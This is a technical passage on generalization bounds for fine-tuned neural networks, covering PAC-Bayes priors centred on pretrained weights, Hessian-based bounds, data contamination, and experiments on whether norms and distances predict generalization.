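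A bound may identify the right quantity to control even when its value is meaningless, and the experiments lend this some support. Very small radii led to underfitting and very large ones to some overfitting, as the theory predicts. But the same prediction would follow from any measure that increases with distance, without the product of norms or the factors of 2. A more specific test is whether the MARS norm does better than the Euclidean norm. It did on five of seven datasets in both Gouk and colleagues' and Li and Zhang's experiments with a single radius, though in Li and Zhang's the largest difference was 1.4 points, and they consider the two norms similar.

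The theorem applies equally to all networks inside the ball, regardless of how they were trained, so it does not predict that projection will beat a penalty. The bound was a good source of ideas for regularizers, but the case for using them depends on measured accuracy, where the evidence is divided. Tests of norm measures across many networks provide a broader check on such rankings.

### Residual connections, normalization and attention

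The theorem covers networks made only of matrices and activation functions applied in sequence. ResNet-101 and language models contain other components, some of which are easier to include in the theorem than others.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. In a ResNet, each block's input has already passed through a ReLU and contains no negative numbers, so another ReLU leaves it unchanged. The connection can therefore be written as extra rows and columns of ones and zeros in the weight matrices. These entries don't change in fine-tuning, so they add nothing to the distance, but they add 1 to the norm of every matrix that receives a connection. The theorem can therefore accommodate ResNet-101's residual connections, though for 100 layers the factors of 2 alone multiply to about 10³⁰.

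Batch normalization rescales each feature using averages over a batch of training images. After training, these averages are fixed, and the rescaling can be folded into the weight matrix. But if fine-tuning updates the averages, the folded matrix may move further than γ from its pretrained value even though the projected weights do not. The distance limit would have to apply to the folded matrix for the theorem to hold.

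Layer normalization, which is common in language models, divides by the standard deviation of each input's own features, so it can't be folded into a fixed matrix. When the features are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can greatly change the output. A small constant in the denominator limits this amplification, but with a typical constant of 0.00001, each layer can still amplify a change by a factor of about 316.

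Attention, the operation that lets a Transformer combine information from different tokens, does not fit this analysis. The weight it gives each token depends on dot products between tokens, so the layer multiplies inputs by each other as well as by matrices. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. If one token's vector is zero, the output for that token can become arbitrarily sensitive to that vector as the other tokens spread further apart. The constant is finite for inputs of bounded size, but according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

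Newhouse and colleagues had to modify attention, rescale residual connections and remove layer normalization to calculate any limit for their language models. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for Li and Zhang's vision transformer, where the distance limit helped most, or for a standard language model fine-tuned on 1,000 requests.

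## Distance weighted by curvature: PAC-Bayes bounds for fine-tuning

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to models with any architecture, including those with attention and layer normalization, because they don't require a limit on how strongly each layer amplifies its input. They do require the loss to lie between 0 and 1, and the developer has to show that the fine-tuned model still does well on its training examples with random noise added to its weights.

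### The charge for moving the weights

The proof compares a model's training error q with its true error p using

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

kl(q‖p) is zero when the two errors are equal and grows as they move apart. For one fixed model, a large difference is so rare that exp(n·kl(q‖p)), averaged over all possible training sets, is at most 2√n. The same bound holds after also averaging over models drawn from the prior P, provided that P doesn't depend on the training set. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, this average over P is at most 2√n/δ for the actual training set.

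Fine-tuning leads to a different distribution, Q. The average of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Taking n·kl(q‖p) as the quantity gives

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², the square-root bound from the start of the report follows.

Now let P be a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights W₀ and Q a Gaussian centred on the fine-tuned weights W, both with standard deviation σ for every weight. A model drawn from Q has weights w = W + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at w is

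(‖w − W₀‖² − ‖w − W‖²)/(2σ²) = ‖W − W₀‖²/(2σ²) + ε·(W − W₀)/σ

KL(Q‖P) is the average of this expression. The last term averages to zero, which leaves ‖W − W₀‖²/(2σ²), the penalty given at the start of the report, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) centres its prior on zero, so the complexity term in its bound is ‖W‖²/(2σ²). Centring the prior on the pretrained model replaces ‖W‖ with the distance the weights move during fine-tuning. For four billion weights with a typical size of 0.02, ‖W‖ is about 1,265, whereas the STAR-1 safety recipe moves them by at most about 25, so the term becomes at least 2,500 times smaller. *LENSLLM* (2025), which derives a bound for fine-tuned transformers, centres its prior on the pretrained model, and *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls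 this the natural choice for reinforcement learning.

The two standard deviations also have to match closely. *FragileFlow* (2026) gives the charge for unequal ones, which adds

(d/2)(s − 1 − ln s)

where d is the number of trained weights and s is the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. If the standard deviations differ by 1%, this adds about 4 nats for a LoRA update with 40,960 weights and about 100,000 nats for a billion weights. The developer therefore has to fix σ before seeing the data, or use a union bound over a list of candidates. Ten candidates add ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

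### How little movement 1,000 examples allow

For a gap of at most t, the square-root bound requires

KL(Q‖P) ≤ 2nt² − ln(2√n/δ)

With n = 1,000, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 20 − 7.1, or 12.9 nats, so the fine-tuned weights can be at most √(2 × 12.9) = 5.1σ from the pretrained ones. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) points out that this budget grows in proportion to the number of fine-tuning examples. The maximum distance therefore grows only with the square root of that number.

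For a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 31,600σ, roughly 6,200 times the longest update the budget allows. If the noisy model makes no mistakes on the training examples, the kl form of the bound raises the budget to 98 nats and the longest allowed update to 14σ.

For the STAR-1 recipe, keeping a distance of 25 within 5.1σ would require noise of about 5 per weight, roughly 250 times the typical size of a weight. The true distance may be much smaller than 25. But if the model stops working once σ exceeds 0.001, the whole update can have a length of at most 0.005, enough to change about 1,700 of the four billion weights by one bfloat16 rounding step.

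These lengths may overstate the effect of the noise, because most of the noise points in directions that hardly affect any one score. If a score is linear in the weights and its gradient has length g, the noise changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σg. An update of length 5.1σ along the gradient changes the score by 5.1σg, or about five standard deviations, regardless of the number of weights. Memorizing 1,000 examples is much harder, because if their gradients were perpendicular and equal in length, an update within the budget could move all of the scores by only 0.16 standard deviations each.

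The number of weights matters because the effects of curvature add up. To second order, the noise raises the average loss by ½σ² tr(H), where H is the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The trace sums the curvature in every direction, so the noise can ruin a model with a billion slightly curved directions even if no single direction contributes much.

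Longer pretraining may make this worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) analyses a simplified model that multiplies two weight matrices. If the noise is large enough, the noisy model's pretraining loss eventually rises as pretraining continues.

### The first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) showed that a network with far more weights than training examples can stay accurate despite the noise. They trained ReLU networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes their result as a milestone.

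They then used gradient descent to minimize the bound itself. This second stage adjusted the centre of Q and gave each weight its own noise variance, so that weights with little effect on the error could take more noise. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which cannot depend on the images.

| | Correct labels (six networks) | Random labels (one network) |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the original network | 1.3–1.8% | 50.8% |
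| Test error of the noisy network | 3.2–3.5% | 50.3% |
| Divergence in nats | 5,144–8,558 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1–22.3% | vacuous |

The bound is lower for correct labels than for random ones, but a held-out bound for the same task was tighter, at about 3%. According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

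The method also relies on having many examples. A divergence of 5,144 nats with 1,000 examples would put the bound above 99%. Dziugaite and Roy chose the prior's variance from a very fine grid, which added a penalty of about 12 nats at the value where they started. That penalty is negligible with 55,000 examples, but it would use up almost the whole budget of 12.9 nats.

### Bringing in the Hessian

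Giving each weight its own noise is one way to use curvature. Another is to put curvature directly into the bound, as Ju, Li and Zhang (2022) do in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*.

If fine-tuning moved the weights by a distance v in a single direction where the loss has curvature h, noise with variance s in that direction raises the average loss by about ½sh. It also contributes v²/(2s) to the divergence, which adds about Cv²/(2ns) to the bound for a loss between 0 and C. More noise increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when s = v√(C/(nh)), where it equals √(Chv²/n).

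Ju and colleagues' theorem has this form for each layer. Let vᵢ be the change in the weights of layer i, written as one long vector, and let Hᵢ⁺ be the Hessian for that layer with any negative curvature set to zero. Up to constants,

gap ≤ Σᵢ √(C·hᵢ/n) + ξ, where hᵢ is the largest value of vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ over the data

and ξ is the error from replacing the loss with its second-order approximation. With C = 1 and n = 1,000, a layer that moves a distance of 1 contributes 0.3 percentage points if the curvature along its path is 0.01, and 32 points if it is 100.

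The Hessian of the loss reflects how the other layers respond to a change in one layer. The main term can therefore use this measured response instead of a product of norms, which assumes the worst response at every layer. The main term also doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. If a weight is multiplied by 10 and the network compensates elsewhere, the squared distance grows by a factor of 100 and the curvature shrinks by the same factor.

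However, the product of norms appears again in the error term ξ. This error shrinks faster than the main term as n grows, but 1,000 examples are too few to offset the enormous products found in deep networks, so the main term alone does not provide a guarantee.

The theorem covers feedforward networks with a bounded loss. The loss and the activation functions must be twice differentiable, and their first and second derivatives must change at a limited rate. Cross-entropy is unbounded, and ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so neither meets these conditions. Clipping the loss and using a smooth activation function would help, but the theorem would still not cover attention layers.

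A more basic problem with the proof is that its prior depends on the training data, which the PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't allow. Ju and colleagues choose the noise covariance that minimizes the bound, because equal noise in all directions would make it looser than necessary. This choice puts all the noise along the line from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights. The prior has the same covariance as the posterior, so it depends on the fine-tuned weights and therefore on the data used to train them.

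A prior with equal noise in all directions avoids this, since the developer has to choose only σ. The same balancing argument gives √(C·tr(Hᵢ⁺)·‖vᵢ‖²/n) for each layer, the form that Ju and colleagues also give for fine-tuning with a distance limit. For a layer of 2,560 by 2,560 weights, this term is 2,560 times larger than the original if the curvature along the path is average. The two terms are close only if the loss curves in few directions and fine-tuning moves mostly along them.

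### Measured gaps and noisy labels

Even without a valid proof, the main term could predict which fine-tuned models have large gaps. Ju and colleagues compared it with the measured gap in loss for seven fine-tuning methods. Li, Ju and Zhang's conference slides show results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for the language model BERT-Base on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences have the same meaning. The final paper instead lists the image datasets as a set of indoor scene photographs and the object collection Caltech-256, so it is unclear which images the plots show.

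In all three plots, methods with a larger Hessian measure tend to have a larger gap. The measure runs from about 0.4 to 1.0 for the image networks, whose gaps are about 0.3 to 0.7. For BERT it runs from about 0.9 to 1.7, roughly three times the measured gaps. Ju and colleagues report that these values are orders of magnitude smaller than earlier bounds, but they give no correlation coefficient, and seven methods are few points for judging a trend. They also took the maximum in hᵢ over both training and test data, so a developer couldn't compute the same number from the training set alone.

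The analysis led to a training method for data with wrong labels. The method limits each layer's distance from the pretrained weights, as Li and Zhang had done, and corrects the loss for the expected labeling errors. To make this correction, it computes the loss for every possible label and multiplies the resulting vector by the inverse of the confusion matrix F, whose entries give the probability that each true label turns into each observed one.

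Suppose there are two labels and each is wrong with probability 0.2. The corrected loss for an example labelled "refuse" is then 1.33 times the loss for "refuse" minus 0.33 times the loss for "answer". Its average over the random mistakes equals the loss for the true label. However, the corrected loss fluctuates more, so the bound grows with the size of the inverse matrix. The absolute values of the two coefficients add up to 1.7 here, but they would add up to 5 if 40% of the labels were wrong.

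With ResNets, the method improved accuracy by an average of 6.43% on randomly corrupted labels. On six image tasks labelled by automatic rules, it improved on earlier methods by 3.26% and reduced the Hessian measure six times more than they did. The guarantee assumes that labelling mistakes depend only on the true class. Automatic rules probably violate this assumption because they tend to fail on particular kinds of images, so the results on these six tasks support the method but not the theorem.

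### Bounds for fine-tuned language models

LoRA greatly reduces the noise problem because only the trained weights need noise. A rank-8 update to one matrix has 40,960 weights, so the noise is about 40 times as long as the largest allowed update, compared with 6,200 times for a billion weights.

The distance has to be measured on the two factors that LoRA trains, A and B, and not on their product. If both factors are 0.1, their squares add up to 0.02, while the square of their product is 0.0001. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which uses the bound to motivate a fine-tuning method for vision-language models, treats the two quantities as equal, which isn't true in general. It also centres the prior for both factors on zero. LoRA usually starts one factor at random values, and these are a better centre because a prior centred on zero counts them as distance before training begins.

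Curvature also depends on how LoRA is initialized. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for query matrices in Qwen3 models. Two initialization schemes, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, had up to 100 times the curvature of standard LoRA, which may explain why they needed a learning rate about 18 times lower. Two models fine-tuned with different schemes may therefore move the same distance but tolerate different amounts of noise.

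Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), computes bounds for Llama-2 models with rank-16 LoRA updates and reports that all the token-level bounds are non-vacuous. The thesis divides the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so uniform guessing among all tokens scores 1. Any pretrained language model does far better than that before fine-tuning, so a bound below 1 is a low standard. The thesis also uses about 10.8 for this logarithm, but Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 10.4, so the normalized values are about 4% too small. A bound on the average loss per token doesn't limit how often the model answers requests it should refuse.

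On very small datasets, a PAC-Bayes bound is loose even with a perfect prior. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) states a bound for adapting a model to one user from K preference examples. With K = 10 and 95% confidence, its formula adds 52 percentage points to the empirical risk even when the divergence from the prior is zero.

Measuring the noisy model's training error also takes a lot of computation. Dziugaite and Roy averaged over 150,000 random draws of the weights. For a language model, each draw requires adding noise to every trained weight and running the model on all 1,000 examples. With 100 draws, their formula adds about 5 percentage points to the measured error at 99% confidence, even if no noisy model makes a mistake.

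### Examples that the pretrained model has already seen

The first step of the proof averages over training sets while holding the prior fixed, so a prior centred on W₀ must be independent of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples.

Suppose all 1,000 requests and their labels were in the pretraining corpus and the model memorized them. Its training error is zero before fine-tuning, so the weights don't need to move and the bound's penalty for distance is zero. Assume also that the noise adds no training errors. The kl form then puts the true error below 0.7%, with 95% confidence. But the model could be guessing on all other requests, with a true error of 50%. Near copies, such as paraphrases or translations, can cause the same failure if the model has learned their answers.

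A model can be pretrained on similar data without invalidating the bound. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, stress that the prior must be independent of the sample used for the bound but may depend on the distribution that produced it. The model may have been trained on millions of other harmful requests, and what it learned from them allows a small update to suffice. Given the pretrained weights, however, the 1,000 examples must still be independent draws from the same distribution as future requests.

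Developers often can't check this. Lamb and colleagues used public safety benchmarks and say only that they are not aware of the benchmarks being in their models' training data. A developer who knows that at most 100 of the 1,000 examples leaked can still correct for the leak. If the expected number of mistakes on all 1,000 examples is ten, it is at most ten on the 900 clean ones, so the developer can use a training error of 1.1% and set n to 900. This works only if the leak affected examples at random. Widely copied requests are more likely to leak, and if they did, the remaining 900 would no longer represent future requests.

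Choosing a checkpoint is easier to account for. If the developer compares 20 pretrained checkpoints on the 1,000 examples and keeps the best, a union bound adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which reduces the allowed distance from 5.1σ to 4.4σ. The 20 candidates must be independent of the examples. If a team has repeatedly adjusted its pretraining mixture to do well on the same examples, the union bound can't be applied this way, because nobody can list the alternatives the team might have chosen.

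Splitting the data gives the developer more freedom. The first part can train or select the prior in any way, and the bound uses only the second part, of size n₂. In the notation used here, the version in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) is

kl(error of Q on part 2 ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ)) / n₂

where P₁ is the prior learned from part 1. The final model can still train on all the examples, as *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) notes. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) traces the technique to Matthias Seeger's early work on PAC-Bayes.

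Training on the first part of the data can cover most of the distance the weights move. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) observes that the divergence is small only if the prior essentially predicts the posterior, and proves that tight bounds sometimes need a prior learned from data. With 1,000 examples, a developer could fine-tune on 500, centre the prior on the result and then continue training on all 1,000. For a gap of 0.1, the second stage can add at most 3.2 nats of divergence, or a distance of 2.5σ. Even if the second stage doesn't move the weights at all, the added term is 8.2 points, compared with 5.5 from using the other 500 examples as a held-out test.

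Splitting the dataset fixes any dependence that arises after the split, such as from choosing a checkpoint using the first part. It doesn't help if the second part was already in the pretraining corpus. In that case, the developer needs examples from outside the corpus, such as requests people wrote after the pretraining data was collected.

### From the noisy model to the deployed one

The guarantee covers a model whose weights are redrawn from Q for every request. Dziugaite and Roy state this explicitly and leave tighter control of the unperturbed network's error for later work. But developers deploy a single model with weights W, and a low average error for its noisy copies alone doesn't guarantee a low error for W.

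If the decision is binary and the score is linear in the weights, W's true error is at most twice the average error of its noisy copies. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the noisy scores spread equally to both sides of W's score, and whenever W is wrong, at least half of its noisy copies are wrong too. For this argument to apply to a deep network, the score would have to stay linear over the whole length of the noise, which is thousands of times the length of the update, so it isn't enough for fine-tuning to be lazy, meaning that the score stays close to linear over the update itself.

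Without linearity, the developer can deploy a majority vote of many noisy copies. The factor of two holds for the vote by the same reasoning, and *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) develops bounds for such votes. But every request then requires many runs of the model.

The developer can also draw the noise once and deploy the resulting model. A single-draw version of the bound replaces the divergence with the logarithm of the density ratio derived above, ‖W − W₀‖²/(2σ²) + ε·(W − W₀)/σ. When ‖W − W₀‖ is at the limit of 5.1σ, this term averages 12.9 nats, with a standard deviation of 5.1 across draws. The guarantee then applies to a fixed set of weights, but the developer has to accept any accuracy lost to the noise.

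A bound that covers W itself requires a limit on how much the noise can change predictions on new inputs as well as on the training examples. Margin-based proofs show that the noise is too small to change any decision, which usually brings the product of layer norms back into the bound. Ju and colleagues use the Hessian instead, which adds the error term ξ. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Than and Phan that gives non-vacuous bounds for trained networks without noise or compression, by partitioning the data in advance.

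Shrinking the posterior's noise to zero doesn't work with a Gaussian prior. A single point has zero probability under any continuous distribution, so the divergence becomes infinite. A prior over a finite set of models avoids this. Lamb and colleagues round and compress the fine-tuning update so that only finitely many updates are possible, and their guarantee applies directly to the judge that a developer deploys.

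## Experiments on whether norms and distances predict generalization

Even a vacuous bound can be useful if the quantity inside it, such as a norm or a distance, is larger in models that generalize worse. Researchers call such a quantity a generalization measure. Ideally, a measure ranks models correctly by their generalization gap, and its bound is non-vacuous and shrinks about as fast as the gap when the training set grows.

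A measure can meet just one of these demands. The bound from counting parameters shrinks like 1/√n but fails the other two. The path-norm bound of April 2026 stayed below 1 on two image tasks, but this doesn't show that it ranks networks correctly.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter showed in earlier experiments that distance from initialization grows with the number of training examples, n. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), they checked whether dividing by √n offsets this growth. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, one image at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10.

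As the number of training images, n, increased, the test error fell as n^−0.43. The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Two bounds that combine these quantities, one by Bartlett and colleagues and a PAC-Bayes version by Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, training on 16 times as many images reduces the test error by more than two thirds but makes the bounds more than six times as large.

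The researchers trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different samples of images, and the distance between the two trained networks also grew with n. Measuring from a better reference point would therefore not have helped, because if all the trained networks had stayed close to some fixed centre, they would have stayed close to each other.

The bounds improved with larger batches, so part of the problem comes from updating the weights after every image. Safety fine-tuning typically uses larger batches (128 examples in the STAR-1 recipe) and starts from pretrained weights, so these growth rates may not apply to it.

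### An example where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no refinement of the norms can help. Uniform convergence requires the training error and true error to be close for every model in a class at once. In their example, this requirement fails even if the class contains only models that training produces, all of which have true error close to zero.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. With n = 1,000, let the signal be a single coordinate, equal to 2/√n (about 0.063) for one label and −2/√n for the other. The noise consists of 1,024,000 Gaussian coordinates, drawn independently of the label and scaled so that the noise vector has a squared length of about 32.

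A linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which adds the input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if −1. The signal weight becomes 2√n, or about 63, so the signal contributes 63 × 0.063 = 4 towards the correct label on every input. The noise weights become the sum of the 1,000 training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

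| Input | Signal's contribution | Noise's contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | +4 | 0, give or take 1 | almost always correct |
| Training example | +4 | +32, give or take 1 | correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | +4 | −32, give or take 1 | wrong |

A new example's noise vector is nearly perpendicular to all the training noise, so the classifier makes about three mistakes per 100,000 new examples. The weights include each training example's noise vector, which adds its squared length, 32, to that example's score. Reversing the noise in the example subtracts 32 instead, and the classifier gets the example wrong.

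Reversing the noise in every training example produces a dataset exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound with 95% confidence can exclude 5% of datasets, but it must exclude the same 5% for all models. The bound therefore applies to both the original and its reversal for at least 90% of datasets. For such a pair, the classifier trained on the original has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the reversed dataset. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it is close to 100 percentage points.

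The standard linear bound has the same problem. The weights move a distance of 6√n, which cancels the √n in the denominator. Even with a ramp-loss threshold of 36, the typical training margin, the bound stays at about 190 points regardless of the number of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell like 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the entire new dataset, even when n was about 60,000.

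The theorem rules out every two-sided uniform convergence bound in the linear example, including any based on norms or distance from initialization. Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous there. The theorem does not rule out a one-sided bound, which would limit only how far the true error can exceed the training error. That is all a developer needs, and the large difference in the example is in the other direction, where the training error exceeds the true error. Such a bound remains hypothetical, however, because existing proof techniques control both directions. The theorem also does not cover stability bounds or training with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights.

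A simplified model can have a good generalization bound even when the original doesn't. In this example, setting all the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with very few parameters, a small true error and a non-vacuous bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested whether measures correctly rank networks by how well they generalize. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and computed over 40 measures. The main analysis covers 2,187 settings on CIFAR-10, from three choices for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that a measure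 could not predict generalization just by tracking differences in training loss.

They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0. They also computed the correlation among networks that differ in only one hyperparameter and averaged these scores over all seven hyperparameters.

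| Measure | All pairs | Average over single changes | Only dropout changes | Only depth changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialization (Frobenius) | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 | 0.526 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.762 | −0.908 |
| Size of the weights (Frobenius) | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 | 0.330 |
| Path norm, measured from zero | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.934 |
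| PAC-Bayes, prior centred on zero | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.076 | 0.546 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 | 0.824 |

Sharpness measures how sensitive the training loss is to changes in the weights. The version in the table depends on how much the weights can change, in the worst case and relative to each weight's size, before the training error reaches about 10%.

A score of −0.263 means that the network closer to its starting weights had the larger gap in about 63% of pairs. One reason is dropout, which switches off random units during training. More dropout usually reduces the gap, but it also made the weights move further. The correlation was also negative among networks trained without weight decay. The theorems can still be correct, because a valid upper limit can be higher for the better of two models. But a developer who chose between two training recipes by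 distance alone would often have picked the worse one.

Gouk and colleagues' distance limits could improve image classifiers even though distance is bad at ranking networks by how well they generalize. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a quantity that improves a model when training penalizes it and one that ranks many trained models correctly.

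### How an average can hide failure

Jiang and colleagues introduced the second kind of score, which averages over changes to one hyperparameter at a time, because a correlation over all pairs of networks can be misleading. For example, a measure based only on network depth, with ties broken at random, scores 0.362 over all pairs, almost as high as the path norm, but only 0.11 on the second score.

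*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this average still hides too much. A measure that was right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about a tenth would still be right 90% of the time on average, but it would be worse than guessing for a developer considering the tenth.

They therefore looked at each measure's worst result. Each comparison involved two settings that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, training set size or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), with ten training runs per setting. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise. Across 1.6 million ranking evaluations, each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction for all pairs of runs in at least one comparison.

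The results varied with the type of change:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data reduces the gap. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Most measures failed in many comparisons. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better, particularly on SVHN.
- **Width.** The gap barely changed with width, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the researchers removed the noisy ones. All measures had a worst-case error close to 100%.
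- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The learning-rate result contrasts with that of Jiang and colleagues, who found a correlation of −0.718 for distance from initialization when only the learning rate changed. Most of their networks used dropout, while those of Dziugaite and colleagues did not, and the two studies also used different measures and ranges. A correlation found in one population of networks may therefore reverse in another. Ju and colleagues plotted only seven fine-tuning methods, far too few to detect such reversals.

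Norms may also correlate with the error without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten changes their norm but none of the classifier's decisions. The norm that training produces may instead reflect how difficult the data were.

### Why no measure can be tight everywhere

A better measure might avoid some of these failures, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on all measures that use only the trained model and its training set. When the class of models is rich enough relative to n, no such measure can be close to the true error for all training algorithms and all data distributions.

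For example, suppose there are 2,000 possible requests, all equally likely, and a coin flip decides the correct label of each one. The class of models contains every possible way to label them. A developer trains a model on 1,000 labelled requests using one of two algorithms.

The lucky algorithm outputs a model chosen in advance, which happens to label all 2,000 requests correctly, so its true error is zero. The guessing algorithm picks at random among all the models that fit the training labels. It gets about half of the requests outside the training set wrong, so its true error is about 25%, or slightly more if the training set contains repeats.

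In both cases, the developer has a model that fits the training set perfectly and whose other labels look random. The developer can't distinguish the two cases by computing anything from the model and the training set, so any estimate is off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them. A valid upper bound has to allow for the guessing algorithm, so it is about 25 points too high for the lucky one.

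Knowing the algorithm would solve the problem here because the lucky algorithm's model doesn't depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. But Gastpar and colleagues also proved that knowing the algorithm isn't always enough. If an algorithm learns some of the tasks in a sufficiently rich class well, no bound can be tight for that algorithm on every task in the class.

Their example uses 11 labels and linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11. Any two of these functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a trained model's true error is either zero or about 91%. An algorithm that favours some of the functions will succeed if the correct one is among them. Otherwise, it may find a favoured function that fits the training data and be wrong on about 91% of new inputs. Any estimate of the true error, even one made with full knowledge of the algorithm, is off by about 45 percentage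 points at least 40% of the time, which is little better than guessing zero or 91% at random.

Pretraining also favours some tasks over others. By analogy, a bound for a fine-tuned model could be tight on tasks that suit the pretrained model, but it would have to be loose on some other tasks or assume that they don't occur. The theorems don't show that a particular bound is loose on a particular task. Gastpar and colleagues accept that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover. They recommend that researchers state which data distributions or algorithms each new bound is meant for.

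### Three ways around the problem

One way is to derive bounds for the particular training algorithm, such as the stability bounds that Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker computed for small classification heads. Measures that use information from training have also had some success at ranking models by their generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues found that the variance of the gradients at the end of training correlated positively with the gap for all seven hyperparameters, with an average correlation of 0.292. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) introduced a measure that adds up sharpness over mini-batches and training steps. On 1,152 models, it correlated much more strongly with the gap than the best sharpness measure from Jiang and colleagues' study.

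Weights can also be measured by their distance from initialization instead of from zero. This distance has the advantage of not growing with width, but it grew with n in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments and ranked networks badly in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested a wide range of measures, including some that use a reference point, by making small changes to training that hardly affected test error. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures all proved unstable.

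In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm measured from zero started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. The test error was similar in both cases. A measure can change this much because different weights can compute the same function, and the optimizer affects which of those weights training reaches.

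The evidence against distance as a predictor of generalization comes mainly from networks trained from random weights, which contain no information about the task. Pretrained weights do contain some, so distance from them could be a better predictor. This is a reason to run the same tests on fine-tuned models, but it doesn't show how they would turn out.

A third option is a PAC-Bayes bound with a well-chosen prior. Zhang and Louis had the most success with a prior over functions instead of weights. Their measure depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. Let Q be the prior restricted to networks that fit all n examples, and let p be the prior probability of drawing such a network. The divergence of Q from the prior is then exactly ln(1/p), and the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound gives

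−ln(1 − true error of Q) ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the true error is at most about 10% if a random network fits the labels with probability p = e^−100. If random networks can fit the labels only by chance, p is 2^−1,000 and the limit is 50.4%, which is vacuous.

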